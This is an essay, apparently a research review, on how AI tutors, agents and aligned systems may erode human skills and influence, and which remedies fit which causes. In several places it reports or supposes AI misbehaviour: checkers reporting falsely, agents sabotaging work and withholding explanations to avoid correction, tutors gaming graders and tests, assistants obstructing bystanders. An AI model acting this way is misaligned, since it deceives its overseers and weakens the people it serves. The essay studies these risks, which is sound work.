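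Companies could instead use AI checkers, which don't get tired, but the grading experiment shows that a checker may report falsely when the truth would lead to an outcome it objects to. If an agent sabotages a project that its checker also objects to, people who can no longer examine the work themselves may never find out.

More speculatively, an agent with its own goals could gain from people's dependence. If it wants to avoid correction, it is better off when nobody can follow its work or manage without it, so it would have a reason to hand over finished answers and explain as little as possible. From outside, it would look just like the harmless homework assistant, but it would intend the loss of skill as a means of avoiding correction.

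No study cited here has found an agent doing this. Skills also fade over months or years, so the argument applies only to an agent whose goals reach that far ahead, and many agents work on one task and then stop. An employer who noticed the decline might also add checks that the agent would rather avoid. Researchers could look for the behaviour with the method Lynch and colleagues used on the graders. They could tell a coding agent in some runs that its explanations make reviewers better at catching its mistakes, and in others that they have no such effect. If the agent explained less when told that its explanations improve reviewers' skill, that would be the first evidence for the argument.

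### The objection that every trained system optimises something

Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that obedient and rebellious machines pose the same problem. It describes all current AI systems as "optimization engines" that pursue whatever goals people give them. YouTube's recommender promoted controversy because it maximised engagement, and an agent told to maximise profit might decide to get rid of regulators. If every system optimises something, the tutor and the blackmailer seem to differ only in degree.

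The objection is right that developers produce nearly all of these systems by optimising a score, and that a badly chosen score can cause harm without malice. But a trained system also has many effects that did not affect its score. Developers optimised a score for both of the tutors described earlier, but training selected for the loss of skill only in the tutor scored on return visits.

An AI can weaken people's abilities even when the score it was trained on measures what they want. Suppose an AI polyp detector does make doctors less attentive when it is off. Its developers trained it to find polyps, which is what doctors and patients want. A better detector might make doctors rely on it even more, so to fix the problem the hospital would have to change how it uses the detector, for example by scheduling regular work without it.

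*The HAL dilemma* also groups together examples that differ in kind. A system that evades regulators to raise profits is using a method its owners did not allow, and it may look for another if they block that one. This is agentic misalignment, even though the owners set the profit goal. An AI tutor that gives answers when students ask for them, and hints when the school tells it to, is not misaligned in this way.

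*Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* classes both the decline of human thinking and blackmail by AI agents as threats to human agency, but it recommends different remedies. For the decline in thinking, it proposes new ways of dividing work between people and AI. For agents that seek power, it proposes a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. A sandbox would not help the student with her algebra, because the tutor can give her every answer from inside it.

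## Whether aligned systems could still disempower a whole society

A sandbox would also do little to protect a society whose members willingly hand their work and decisions to AI systems that do as they are told. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state in this way, even if no AI system sought power and each one met the goals its users set. If the argument is right, this would be capability-driven harm to humanity as a whole. But most of the argument is about the future, and critics doubt that it holds unless the systems are misaligned.

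### How people could lose their influence

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why institutions serve people. People deliberately influence institutions when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Institutions also depend on people, which gives them a reason to serve people even without that influence. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reason to educate its citizens and be careful about mistreating them, since its soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on things they want, so other firms make those things. Ideas also depend on people, since a creed that ruins its followers tends to die out with them.

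AI could become cheaper to employ than people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all mental work, which would leave workers few other tasks to move to.

Competition would push institutions to hand more decisions to AI. A company that has a manager approve every purchase is slower than a rival that lets an AI system decide. An army that waits for human officers may lose to one that does not. Firms and workers may also stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to take it over. Junior analysts who never get to draft a report would be an early example. The resulting shortage of skilled people then makes the machines more attractive.

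As institutions need people less, people lose influence over them. A strike doesn't hurt an employer who can do without the strikers, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies loses little by neglecting its citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can spread damage to one another as well as correct one another's failures. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising to win laws and attitudes that let them replace more. Even a sensible correction can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

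All this could happen while people grow richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people decide how to spend 60 of them. Later it produces 2,000 units and people decide how to spend 120. They have twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 60% to 6%, and the rest of the economy has little to do with them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems also outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

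People could lose their influence without any AI system wanting that to happen. One system lowers a company's costs and another collects taxes accurately. Both would do the same work if people kept all their influence, so the loss is a side effect by the test used for the homework assistant.

### Which steps people have observed

| Step | Already observed | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Governments that live on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens | Institutions that no longer needed people at all would largely stop serving them |
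| AI becomes the cheaper participant | AI does some tasks for less than people do | AI does nearly all tasks for less |
| Competition rewards those who hand over more | Firms adopt AI to save money, and states compete to develop it | Those who keep people in charge fail or fall far behind |
| People lose influence as institutions need them less | Young people's employment has lagged in jobs exposed to AI, which may have other causes and is not itself a loss of influence | Votes, strikes and spending stop making much difference |
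| The economy, culture and the state make one another worse | The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape laws and attitudes | AI strengthens this process until people can't reverse it |

All the other steps depend on the first, which is hard to test because no modern state has ever done without its people. Oil states come closest, but the evidence from them is mixed. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, although it was already a democracy when it found the oil and still taxes its citizens. A country with strong institutions might therefore keep serving people for some time after it stopped needing them.

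Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, including while electricity and computers spread, which is also some reassurance about jobs. They think AI will break this pattern because it can also do the new jobs that automation creates. In their simplified model, wages rise at first, while people are still needed for the remaining tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything. If that is right, rising wages today would not be evidence against the forecast.

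One example cited from culture is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that users discovered in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became part of the data on which companies trained later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models can easily reproduce it. People also spread it because they found it entertaining, so it does not yet show culture developing without them.

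### Losing influence while keeping an ability

People's influence doesn't always depend on their abilities. Dockworkers lose the power to stop a port by striking once automatic cranes do their work for less, even if they are as skilled as ever. An heiress who can't read a company's accounts can still choose who runs it if she owns most of the shares.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three things that people might lose:

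- *Domination* means that someone holds illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach who sets the training with the team's consent has power over the players but does not dominate them.
- *Incapacitation* means that people lose the capacity to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming friendships.
- *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

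None of these is the same as losing a skill. Incapacitation comes closest, but a farmer who loses his land can no longer feed himself even though he still knows how to farm. Kulveit and colleagues' relative disempowerment is mainly disenfranchisement, and their absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation. Their account would also involve domination if, for example, a government used AI police to suppress protest. The government would then be dominating its citizens through AI.

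Bales writes about AI systems that seek power and get it, so his conclusions do not apply directly to a gradual loss of influence. He accepts that many systems with narrow goals could together disenfranchise humanity without aiming to, but leaves that possibility for others to examine. He also points out that very capable systems would have little reason to dominate people whose labour they didn't need and whose resistance didn't threaten them. People could therefore lose their influence without anyone trying to control them.

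In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. For example, if trading systems make a food market too fast and complicated for anyone to regulate, a government may fail to keep bread affordable even though no system aimed to raise its price.

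Losing skills can still speed up a loss of influence. Citizens who can't understand an AI-drafted law will struggle to object to it, just as supervisors who can't read an agent's code struggle to question its report.

### The objection that the story needs misaligned AI or powerful people

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he describes as very rough, that the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He accepts that people would stop earning wages, but says that humans would own the machines by default and receive the income as profit. They could have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition among easily copied systems would push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People would still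 hold the wealth, though ownership might be extremely unequal.

Davidson argues that if people hold the wealth, they will also shape culture, because they pay for it. AI systems may produce most films and articles, and some will exploit people's weaknesses, as some apps already do. But people who fall for this will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are doing well.

His argument about the state concerns the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies. He agrees that governments may neglect citizens whose work they don't need, but he sees no good reason for these leaders to compete until they lose everything themselves. They are few, they deal with one another repeatedly, and they would have truthful, highly capable AI advisers to warn them of a coming disaster and help them reach agreement. He guesses that all humans being disempowered despite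 solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Davidson also rejects the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and he compares keeping them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make important decisions. If an aligned system would decide better, and in people's interests, refusing to let it could be a grave mistake. This is a strong objection to measuring disempowerment by how many decisions people make for themselves. A patient who lets a good surgeon decide where to cut gains more control over her life than she gives up. But the comparison fails for a society that no longer has any means of changing its AI systems, because the patient can choose another surgeon.

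He adds that a gradual problem gives people time to respond, and that they could put millions of AI researchers to work on any remaining flaws in alignment. A half-aligned world might therefore not last, because its systems would be either aligned well enough to help correct themselves or misaligned enough to seek power, which is the more familiar danger. But people would have to notice the problem first, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy to look healthy by the usual measures while people's influence shrinks.

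Davidson then makes the strongest case he can against his own argument. Companies might know how to make truthful AI but decline to sell it, because customers prefer systems that flatter them and their political side, and because truthful systems would embarrass the companies. Governments might likewise prefer AI that justifies what they are doing. Nobody would then get the warning his argument relies on. He found this case more convincing than he expected, but still thinks such an extreme outcome is unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, which may carry over to other subjects, and because the companies' own employees would want honest answers.

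### Aligned to whom?

Jan Kulveit, replying in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asked whom a government's AI systems would be aligned to. If they serve the president personally, the country has moved from a republic towards a dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would resist. If they serve the state as an institution, they may carry on its business regardless of what the people nominally in charge want, leaving those people to approve decisions they did not make. He thinks that even now the head of a large institution is often closer to its servant than its master.

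Kulveit uses the example of the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs for medieval kings who had real influence over the taxes and could spend the money. The agency is still named for the king, but he no longer decides what is taxed or how the money is spent. Kulveit suggests that AI systems could similarly collect income in people's names while those people have little say in how it is used.

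Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. The objection weakens the example but leaves open the question of whom the systems serve. Davidson gives a better reply, asking why officials who saw their power slipping would not change the systems' goals, and why an AI system aligned to the state would not pursue the state's stated purposes, which include protecting its people.

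Kulveit also disputes the economic argument, because owning shares protects people only as long as the state enforces their property rights. Someone replying on his behalf pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If nobody can earn a wage, everyone is in the pensioner's position. Kulveit also argues that culture shapes what people want to buy with their money, so whoever produces most of that culture can influence even the rich.

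David Krueger, another of the paper's authors, replied that leaders may fail to cooperate even if their AI systems serve them well. A ruler might accept a bargain in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years and then his AI takes over. Rivals who refuse such bargains fall behind, so even those who care about the distant future feel pressure to accept. Leaders who want to cooperate must still agree on how to divide the benefits, and there may be no division they all consider fair. Good advice doesn't remove these obstacles. Another commenter asked why present-day leaders so often choose bad advisers when better ones are available.

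Krueger's example needs no deception or disobedience by any AI system. But he says his main worry is that competitors will use unsafe systems even when a solution to alignment exists, because he expects safe systems to perform much worse. In that case, the systems people use are misaligned, and Davidson's objection still applies. The worry supports the claim that solving the technical problem may not be enough, but not the claim that society could lose its influence to aligned systems.

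### What depends on the word "aligned"

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for several things.

| What "aligned" means | Could people still lose their influence? |
|---|---|
| The system does what its developer or user wants, without terrible mistakes | Kulveit thinks so. Davidson worries much less about this than about AI that seeks power, but accepts that a few people could end up with most of the influence |
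| The system serves an institution | Kulveit thinks so. Davidson expects the people in charge to notice and correct it |
| The system is truthful and represents each person's real interests | Davidson thinks such systems would prevent most of the harm. Krueger doubts that competition would leave room for them |
| The system brings about what humanity would want after careful thought | Hardly, unless humanity would choose to give up its influence |

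Kulveit accepts that his argument requires misalignment if "aligned" has the last of these meanings. But under that meaning the objection is almost true by definition, because any unwanted loss of influence would show that the systems were not aligned. It leaves open whether an AI company could cause the loss with systems that do what their users ask. Kulveit and colleagues add to the confusion by also calling an economy or a state "aligned" when it gives people what they want, so in their terms a society can be misaligned even when its machines are aligned.

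Three disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same definition. Kulveit and Davidson disagree about whether legal ownership and high office would still bring real control once AI systems did all the work. Krueger and Davidson disagree about whether competition is too strong for a small group of leaders to restrain, and about whether people would get honest advice and act on it. These are questions of fact about institutions that do not exist yet, and neither side has measured the forces its argument relies on.

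The two sides are closer than they sound, though, on the claim that AI can weaken people without goals or intent. Davidson grants that aligned AI could leave most people without influence while a small number of owners and officials kept theirs. He also grants that this could happen without anyone planning it, because the owners could let markets and culture take their course. If a few hundred people make every important decision in a society, nearly all its members are disempowered. The dispute about misalignment is mostly about whether those few hundred would lose their power too.

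### When a system changes what people want

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that doing what people want is not a good enough standard. They say this standard treats people's wishes as fixed, although the people around us, our habits and the AI systems we use all help to form them. A system that tries to satisfy someone can succeed by learning what she wants or by changing it into something easier to supply.

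Suppose an assistant recommends one activity to a woman each evening and is scored on the share of recommendations she accepts. She is equally likely to want music, chess or a walk, and the assistant can't tell which, so she accepts about a third of its suggestions. If it recommends music every evening for a year, she may come to want music nine evenings out of ten and accept 90% of its suggestions. The assistant would then be better at giving her what she wants, but she would have lost most of her interest in chess and walks.

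Mitelut and colleagues simulated people who take recommendations from truthful systems that never coerce them. They report that chance biases in the recommendations could grow, and that AI systems able to affect people's values could change those values drastically even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. These results depend on assumptions about how people form their values, so they don't show how easily real people change, since their values can also shift through boredom, arguments with friends and new hobbies.

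Their stronger claim is that intent-aligned systems will converge on reducing human agency, meaning people's power to control their present and future goals. The argument doesn't support a claim that strong. Narrowing people's wishes raises a system's score only if the score covers a long enough period for the change to have an effect, as with the companion app that learned to isolate its user. If an assistant is scored on single evenings, what the woman will want next year doesn't affect tonight's score. If the score covers the whole year, her loss of agency may itself raise the score rather than being only a side effect, as with the tutor scored on return visits.

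Mitelut and colleagues conclude that developers should aim separately to preserve human agency, rather than assume that an obedient system will preserve it. That advice is reasonable even if the convergence they predict does not occur.

### An assistant that helps one person and hinders another

A system can also serve its user faithfully at someone else's expense. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in a simulated five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each try to reach a target square, and a new target appears whenever one of them succeeds. An AI assistant learns to help the user by moving boxes, and its training score does not depend on how well the bystander does.

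They measured each person's influence as "empowerment", which is how much her choices over the next three moves determine what state the world ends up in:

E = I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state, A is the bystander's sequence of moves, S′ is the state after them, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about S′. Suppose she makes only one move, is equally likely to go in any of four directions, and would reach a different square in each. Her empowerment is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If boxes block her on every side, all four choices leave her where she is, and her empowerment is 0 bits.

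Yang and colleagues added up the bystander's empowerment over each run, giving later moves less weight. They counted her as disempowered if the total was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's own empowerment and others to work out the user's target and help her reach it. They tested four levels of assistant capability, each on 100 randomly generated layouts.

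| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered when it maximised the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when it inferred the user's target |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capability did not always make things worse. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment did less harm once it could move any box, perhaps because it could then help the user in more ways without obstructing the bystander. But the power to freeze the bystander for three steps made the target-inferring assistant harmful in almost every layout. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user's progress. The empowerment-maximising assistant already expected her to move at random, so it had less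 reason to freeze her.

The freezing is poor evidence of harm without intent. If the suggested explanation is right, the assistant would not have frozen a bystander who was going to stand still anyway. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it intended to stop her as a means of helping the user, though it bore her no ill will. A better example comes from layouts where the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant left the box there because moving it would not help the user.

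That example also shows a weakness in the percentages. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so a trained assistant that leaves her alone counts as disempowering her. The percentages therefore mix cases where the assistant took influence away with cases where it failed to provide any. A comparison with no assistant would separate them. The simulated people also never adapt, complain or bargain. The bystander gets no better or worse at finding her way, so the experiment measures influence rather than ability.

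Helping one person and preserving other people's influence are separate aims, and a developer can pursue the first without the second. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the user's and bystander's combined empowerment, it raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had lowered it, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached her targets less often. A company selling such assistants would have to persuade customers to accept less effective help for the sake of strangers. Krueger worries about this kind of competitive pressure.

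### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual disempowerment scenarios treat the public as onlookers, a criticism that has little to do with alignment. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe the processes that worsen the loss of influence but not those that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. People who feel that a machine is taking away their freedom may resist it for that reason alone.

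He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government keeps tight control over how companies use the technology. These differences could lead to several futures instead of one global decline. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment could also frighten people into limiting AI, which could keep the forecast from coming true. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such anticipation becomes strong enough to change the course of AI development.

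The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether the state, the market and culture could restrain one another, and they discuss protest, though mainly to argue that AI surveillance and policing would make it less effective. But Jedlička is right that they spend little time on conflict, and his examples make a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely. He accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that governments might suppress a revolt and strengthen the existing order.

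The screenwriters in his historical examples had leverage because the studios still needed scripts from them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would remove that kind of leverage, so past strikes are weak evidence about what people could achieve once employers and governments no longer needed them, though much better evidence about what people can achieve before then.

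## Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

People who still have leverage over employers and AI companies need to know what to ask for, and the right remedy depends on what caused the loss. Rules on how studios may use AI can protect a screenwriter's job, but similar rules in a school would not help a student who can't do algebra because her AI tutor answers every question.

| Cause of the loss | Typical sign | What to change | What would probably fail |
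|---|---|---|---|
| How people and the AI divide the work | The loss stops when people use the same model differently | Who attempts, checks and corrects the work | A more accurate model |
| What training rewards | The loss stops when the developer retrains the model on a different score | The score | Telling users to be careful |
| A company's aim | Records show that the company chose the score because dependence pays | The company's income or its legal duties | Retraining the model once, since the company can reverse it |
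| Competition between firms | A firm that holds back loses customers or money to its rivals | Rules or payments that cover every firm | One firm's restraint |

A single case can have several of these causes. A company's aim influences which score it uses, and the score influences whether the tutor gives answers or hints. Changing the company's aim would therefore have the widest effect, but doing so through a new law may take years. A teacher can change the homework rules within a week.

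### Why a more obedient assistant may not help

Suppose the student asks an assistant for the answers to 20 algebra problems. A weak assistant solves 12, so she has to work out the other eight herself. A better assistant gives her all 20 answers, as she asked, and she gets less practice as a result.

Better instruction-following helps if someone has asked for the right thing. The instructor in the 19-university trial whose assistant kept giving away answers needed a model that followed instructions more reliably. A student who says in September that she wants to pass an unaided exam has also given the assistant a reason to withhold the answer when she types "just tell me" in November, so the assistant has to decide which request to follow.

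Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, blame "unstructured delegation" for deskilling and argue that safety requires designing the person and the AI as one system, rather than controlling the AI. They offer no new data. Their diagnosis fits the student's case, but a better division of work would not stop an agent from secretly sabotaging a project, as Gemini did in simulation.

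### Giving the learner more of the work

The guided tutor in the Turkish trial prevented most of the loss by withholding solutions. But Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2025), in *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both*, found a problem with making learners do as much as possible. They followed 329 students through a 12-week university course in design and programming. Students wrote study materials for one another, such as multiple-choice questions, and an AI commented on their drafts. The researchers randomly assigned each student to receive direct suggestions, questions to reflect on, or a mixture.

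| Feedback | Drafts that students revised | Average time before submitting | Quality of the final work, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 21.1% | 108 seconds | 3.62 |
| Reflective | 12.1% | 87 seconds | 3.72 |
| Mixed | 27.5% | 98 seconds | 3.75 |

Students who received only questions were the least likely to revise. Alsaiari and colleagues suggest that some may have thought about the questions and reasonably kept their drafts. Others may not have known what to do with the questions. The difference between mixed and direct feedback could easily be due to chance, as could the differences in time and quality, although Fan writes that mixed feedback outperformed both other kinds.

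The trial didn't test what students could do without feedback, so it can't show which kind builds skill. It does show that learners don't always do the work a designer leaves to them. Long feedback may also put them off. In *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (2025), some students complained that AI feedback was too dense to read comfortably in a small window.

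A designer can also leave full answers available and try to change how often people ask for them. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave guidance by default and a complete answer only on request. Some participants saw messages between problems about how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their skills. Some earned points for independence: 10 for a correct answer with no AI or only general guidance, 5 if they used an intermediate result, and 1 if they asked for the whole solution.

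The messages cut the odds of asking for a complete answer by 53% and raised the odds of success on a later unaided test by 51%. If people would otherwise have solved 60% of the test problems, they would solve about 69% with the messages. Maier and colleagues found no evidence that the points changed either result. Perhaps people didn't care about points, or the messages made them notice something they had missed.

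Liu and colleagues call remedies aimed at users "band-aids", because people will still be tempted to hand their work to AI. Messages to users worked better than that label suggests in one experiment with fractions. But people may stop reading them by the fiftieth session, and nobody has tested that yet.

Teaching people about AI's faults is another remedy aimed at users. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes exposing learners to mild doses of AI error and flattery so that they learn when to accept an answer, when to check it and when to ask an expert. He says the method is untested for AI. It might protect someone whose chatbot tells her that her sister is toxic. It would do less for the algebra student, because her assistant's answers are correct and she would be right to trust them.

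### Practising a social skill with an AI coach

An AI can also give feedback on a learner's work without doing any of it. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, tested this with 968 Americans. Each had three four-minute text conversations with an AI that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or whose parent had cancer. Between conversations, 231 randomly chosen participants received feedback from an AI coach, another 247 received the feedback and watched two short videos by a human coach, and the rest received only the videos or nothing.

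An AI judge scored how well participants encouraged the other person to talk, acknowledged feelings and showed understanding. It took off points for unwanted advice, talking about oneself and dismissing feelings. Compared with the group that received nothing, the total score rose by 0.55 standard deviations with the videos, 0.98 with the AI coach and 1.26 with both.

The gain of 0.98 is very large for this field, but it applies to the six habits combined. Individually, the habits improved by 0.22 to 0.59. Only 21.6% of the people who had the coach alone improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of those who received nothing.

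GPT-4o both coached participants and judged their conversations, using the same list of habits, so participants may partly have learned how to score well with GPT-4o. To check this, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 people to compare pairs of conversations. These people usually preferred the conversation with the higher AI score when the gap was large. For a gap the size of the coach's average effect, Kumar and colleagues say people would choose the higher-scored conversation about two-thirds of the time, but their statistical model implies about 58%.

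This is much closer to a test of social skill than the questionnaires in the companion chatbot trials. It supports the idea that people can use AI to practise a skill instead of avoiding it. But participants took the test minutes after the coaching, and they were talking to another AI. A trial would have to follow them for months to show whether they comfort their friends any better.

### Setting aside time without AI

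The oldest remedy for deskilling is regular practice without the machine. Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that plant operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical. Her reasoning also applies to programmers and doctors.

Practising without AI can harm people other than the person practising. Suppose a detector lets a doctor find adenomas in 30 patients out of 100 instead of 25. If she does 100 examinations without it to keep up her skill, five patients leave with adenomas she would have found with it. A hospital could avoid this by having her mark suspicious spots on recorded examinations and then compare her marks with the detector's. She could practise looking for adenomas this way, though not moving the camera.

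No study cited here has measured how much unaided practice is enough. An employer would have to find out by testing staff without AI every few months and increasing the practice if their scores fell.

### The study modes that AI companies offer

OpenAI's study mode, Google's Guided Learning and Anthropic's Learning Mode are settings that make each company's chatbot behave more like a tutor. Study mode uses OpenAI's ordinary model, with instructions to guide students step by step and check their understanding. OpenAI wrote these instructions with teachers and scientists.

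The trials of these modes come from the companies that make them. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised study of more than 300 college students who prepared for exams in sessions of about 40 minutes. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than those who used ordinary websites without AI. In neuroscience, the groups' scores did not clearly differ, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time.

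The comparison group had no AI, so the study can't show that study mode teaches better than ordinary ChatGPT. Students at Middlebury also learned more with an ordinary chatbot than without one. OpenAI would need to add a group using standard ChatGPT to isolate the effect of study mode.

Contractor and Reyes describe a larger trial by Google's LearnLM Team in Sierra Leone. The team randomly assigned 48 mathematics classrooms to use Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to continue with standard lessons. This design can test whether Guided Learning helps in a supervised class, but not whether it helps a pupil alone at home, who can close it and ask Google's ordinary chatbot for the answer.

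None of the studies cited here is an independent randomised trial of one of these modes. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) noted that nobody had yet evaluated them systematically in live classrooms. *TeachLM* (2025) reported that when all three were tried by hand, dozens of times, they often gave away answers and failed to deal properly with confusion. But the test was informal, the team was developing its own education model, and the companies have since released newer models.

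Furze (2025) notes in *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode* that a frustrated or bored student can switch the mode off, a problem that better teaching would not solve. A school could lock it on in its own accounts, but students may have other accounts. Study mode is therefore most useful to people who already want to learn, and they may need it least.

### Rewarding what people can do alone

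Developers could instead train the ordinary model to care about its users' long-term ability. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* says the company plans to train the behaviour directly into its main models once it has learned what works. Liu and colleagues want developers to optimise what people can do without AI as well as what they can do with it.

User satisfaction and assisted performance are poor substitutes for such a measure. Measuring satisfaction would not have revealed the benefit in the trial by Li and colleagues, where unaided exam scores rose but course ratings did not (−0.10 standard deviations, with a margin of error that includes zero). Assisted performance can be misleading. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people who did best at a board game with AI help tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.307). Weaker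 players may have relied on the AI more, but even then, a developer who rewarded assisted scores would not be rewarding unaided ability.

A better measure would test different versions of the assistant with the procedure for detecting a lost ability. Each version's score would be its users' average unaided result minus a comparison group's average.

This takes a lot of people. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two versions, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, the developer needs

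n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

tested users for each version. A thumbs-up, by contrast, arrives within seconds and can be used to score a single conversation. Ability tests are therefore practical for choosing between a few finished versions, but not for rewarding millions of individual replies.

To reward individual replies, a developer needs a quicker measure that predicts later ability. OpenAI is building automatic graders that assess whether a conversation follows good teaching principles and whether a learner persists over time. It is testing the whole set of measures with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. The graders' scores could be a useful training signal if they predict students' unaided results months later.

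A model trained on such graders could also learn to get high scores from them without teaching anyone. If the grader scores guiding questions highly, the model might ask ten when one explanation would do. A tutor can game real tests too. If it runs the first test itself, it could word the questions confusingly, so that a student who should score 40 scores 30, and her later score of 60 looks like a gain of 30 instead of 20. It could also drill the kinds of problem that appear on the test, or discourage weak students until they drop out and no longer lower the average.

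Outside examiners, unseen problems and random comparison groups would prevent most of this, as long as the developer also includes people who drop out when measuring outcomes. Even then, training rewards only what the tests measure, so a tutor trained on algebra results isn't rewarded for preserving a student's writing ability or her desire to keep learning.

### When an adult only wants the answer

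An assistant that protects people's abilities can easily become a nuisance. A tenant who has to answer a letter in French by five o'clock does not want a grammar lesson. If she has decided that she doesn't need to learn French, an assistant that withholds the translation for her own good treats her like a child. This is a strong objection to making long-term ability the main objective for everyone.

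It has less force when the person has asked to learn. The same tenant may enrol in a French course and tell the assistant to make her try first. Holding her to that the next evening, when she is tired, respects her own choice. She should still be able to change her mind, perhaps after an hour's delay, which is long enough for a moment's impatience to pass but too short to trap her.

It also has less force when other people depend on the skill. A hospital that makes doctors practise without a detector is protecting patients. Parents and schools already decide for children that homework matters more than an evening off.

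For most other adults, the approach that Maier and colleagues tested is a reasonable compromise. The assistant gives the answer and tells people how much of the work they have been handing over. It should let them turn these messages off. It should never secretly give a worse answer to make them practise, because they could not tell whether it had made a mistake or was holding back on purpose.

Restricting help can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can demotivate weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system. A stuck student who gets only hints may keep asking for more until she has the whole solution, and learn mainly that she can't do it alone.

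### When one company's restraint is not enough

Suppose two companion apps have a million users each, who each talk for an hour a day. One company limits its users to half an hour, and 400,000 of them move to the other app. Total use falls from 2 million hours a day to 1.7 million. If both companies had set the limit and nobody had left, it would have fallen to 1 million. The company that set the limit has lost 40% of its users and achieved only 30% of that reduction, and its investors may not let it keep the limit.

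The same problem arises with the junior analyst who drafts reports. Her employer saves $79 by giving a draft to an AI system and expects to lose only $50 in future value, although the full value of her practice is $100. Paying the employer $30 for each draft a trainee writes would change the decision, because her practice would then be worth $80 to the employer. The industry could fund the payment with a levy on all its firms, including those that hire experienced analysts and train nobody. The payment would be worthwhile overall because the practice is worth more than the saving, but a regulator would have to check that trainees wrote the drafts.

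### What the law can do without proving intent

A company can be legally liable for harm it didn't intend. Under negligence law, it can be liable for failing to take reasonable care to prevent a harm it should have foreseen. Under strict liability, an injured person only has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data, but not a student's failure to learn algebra.

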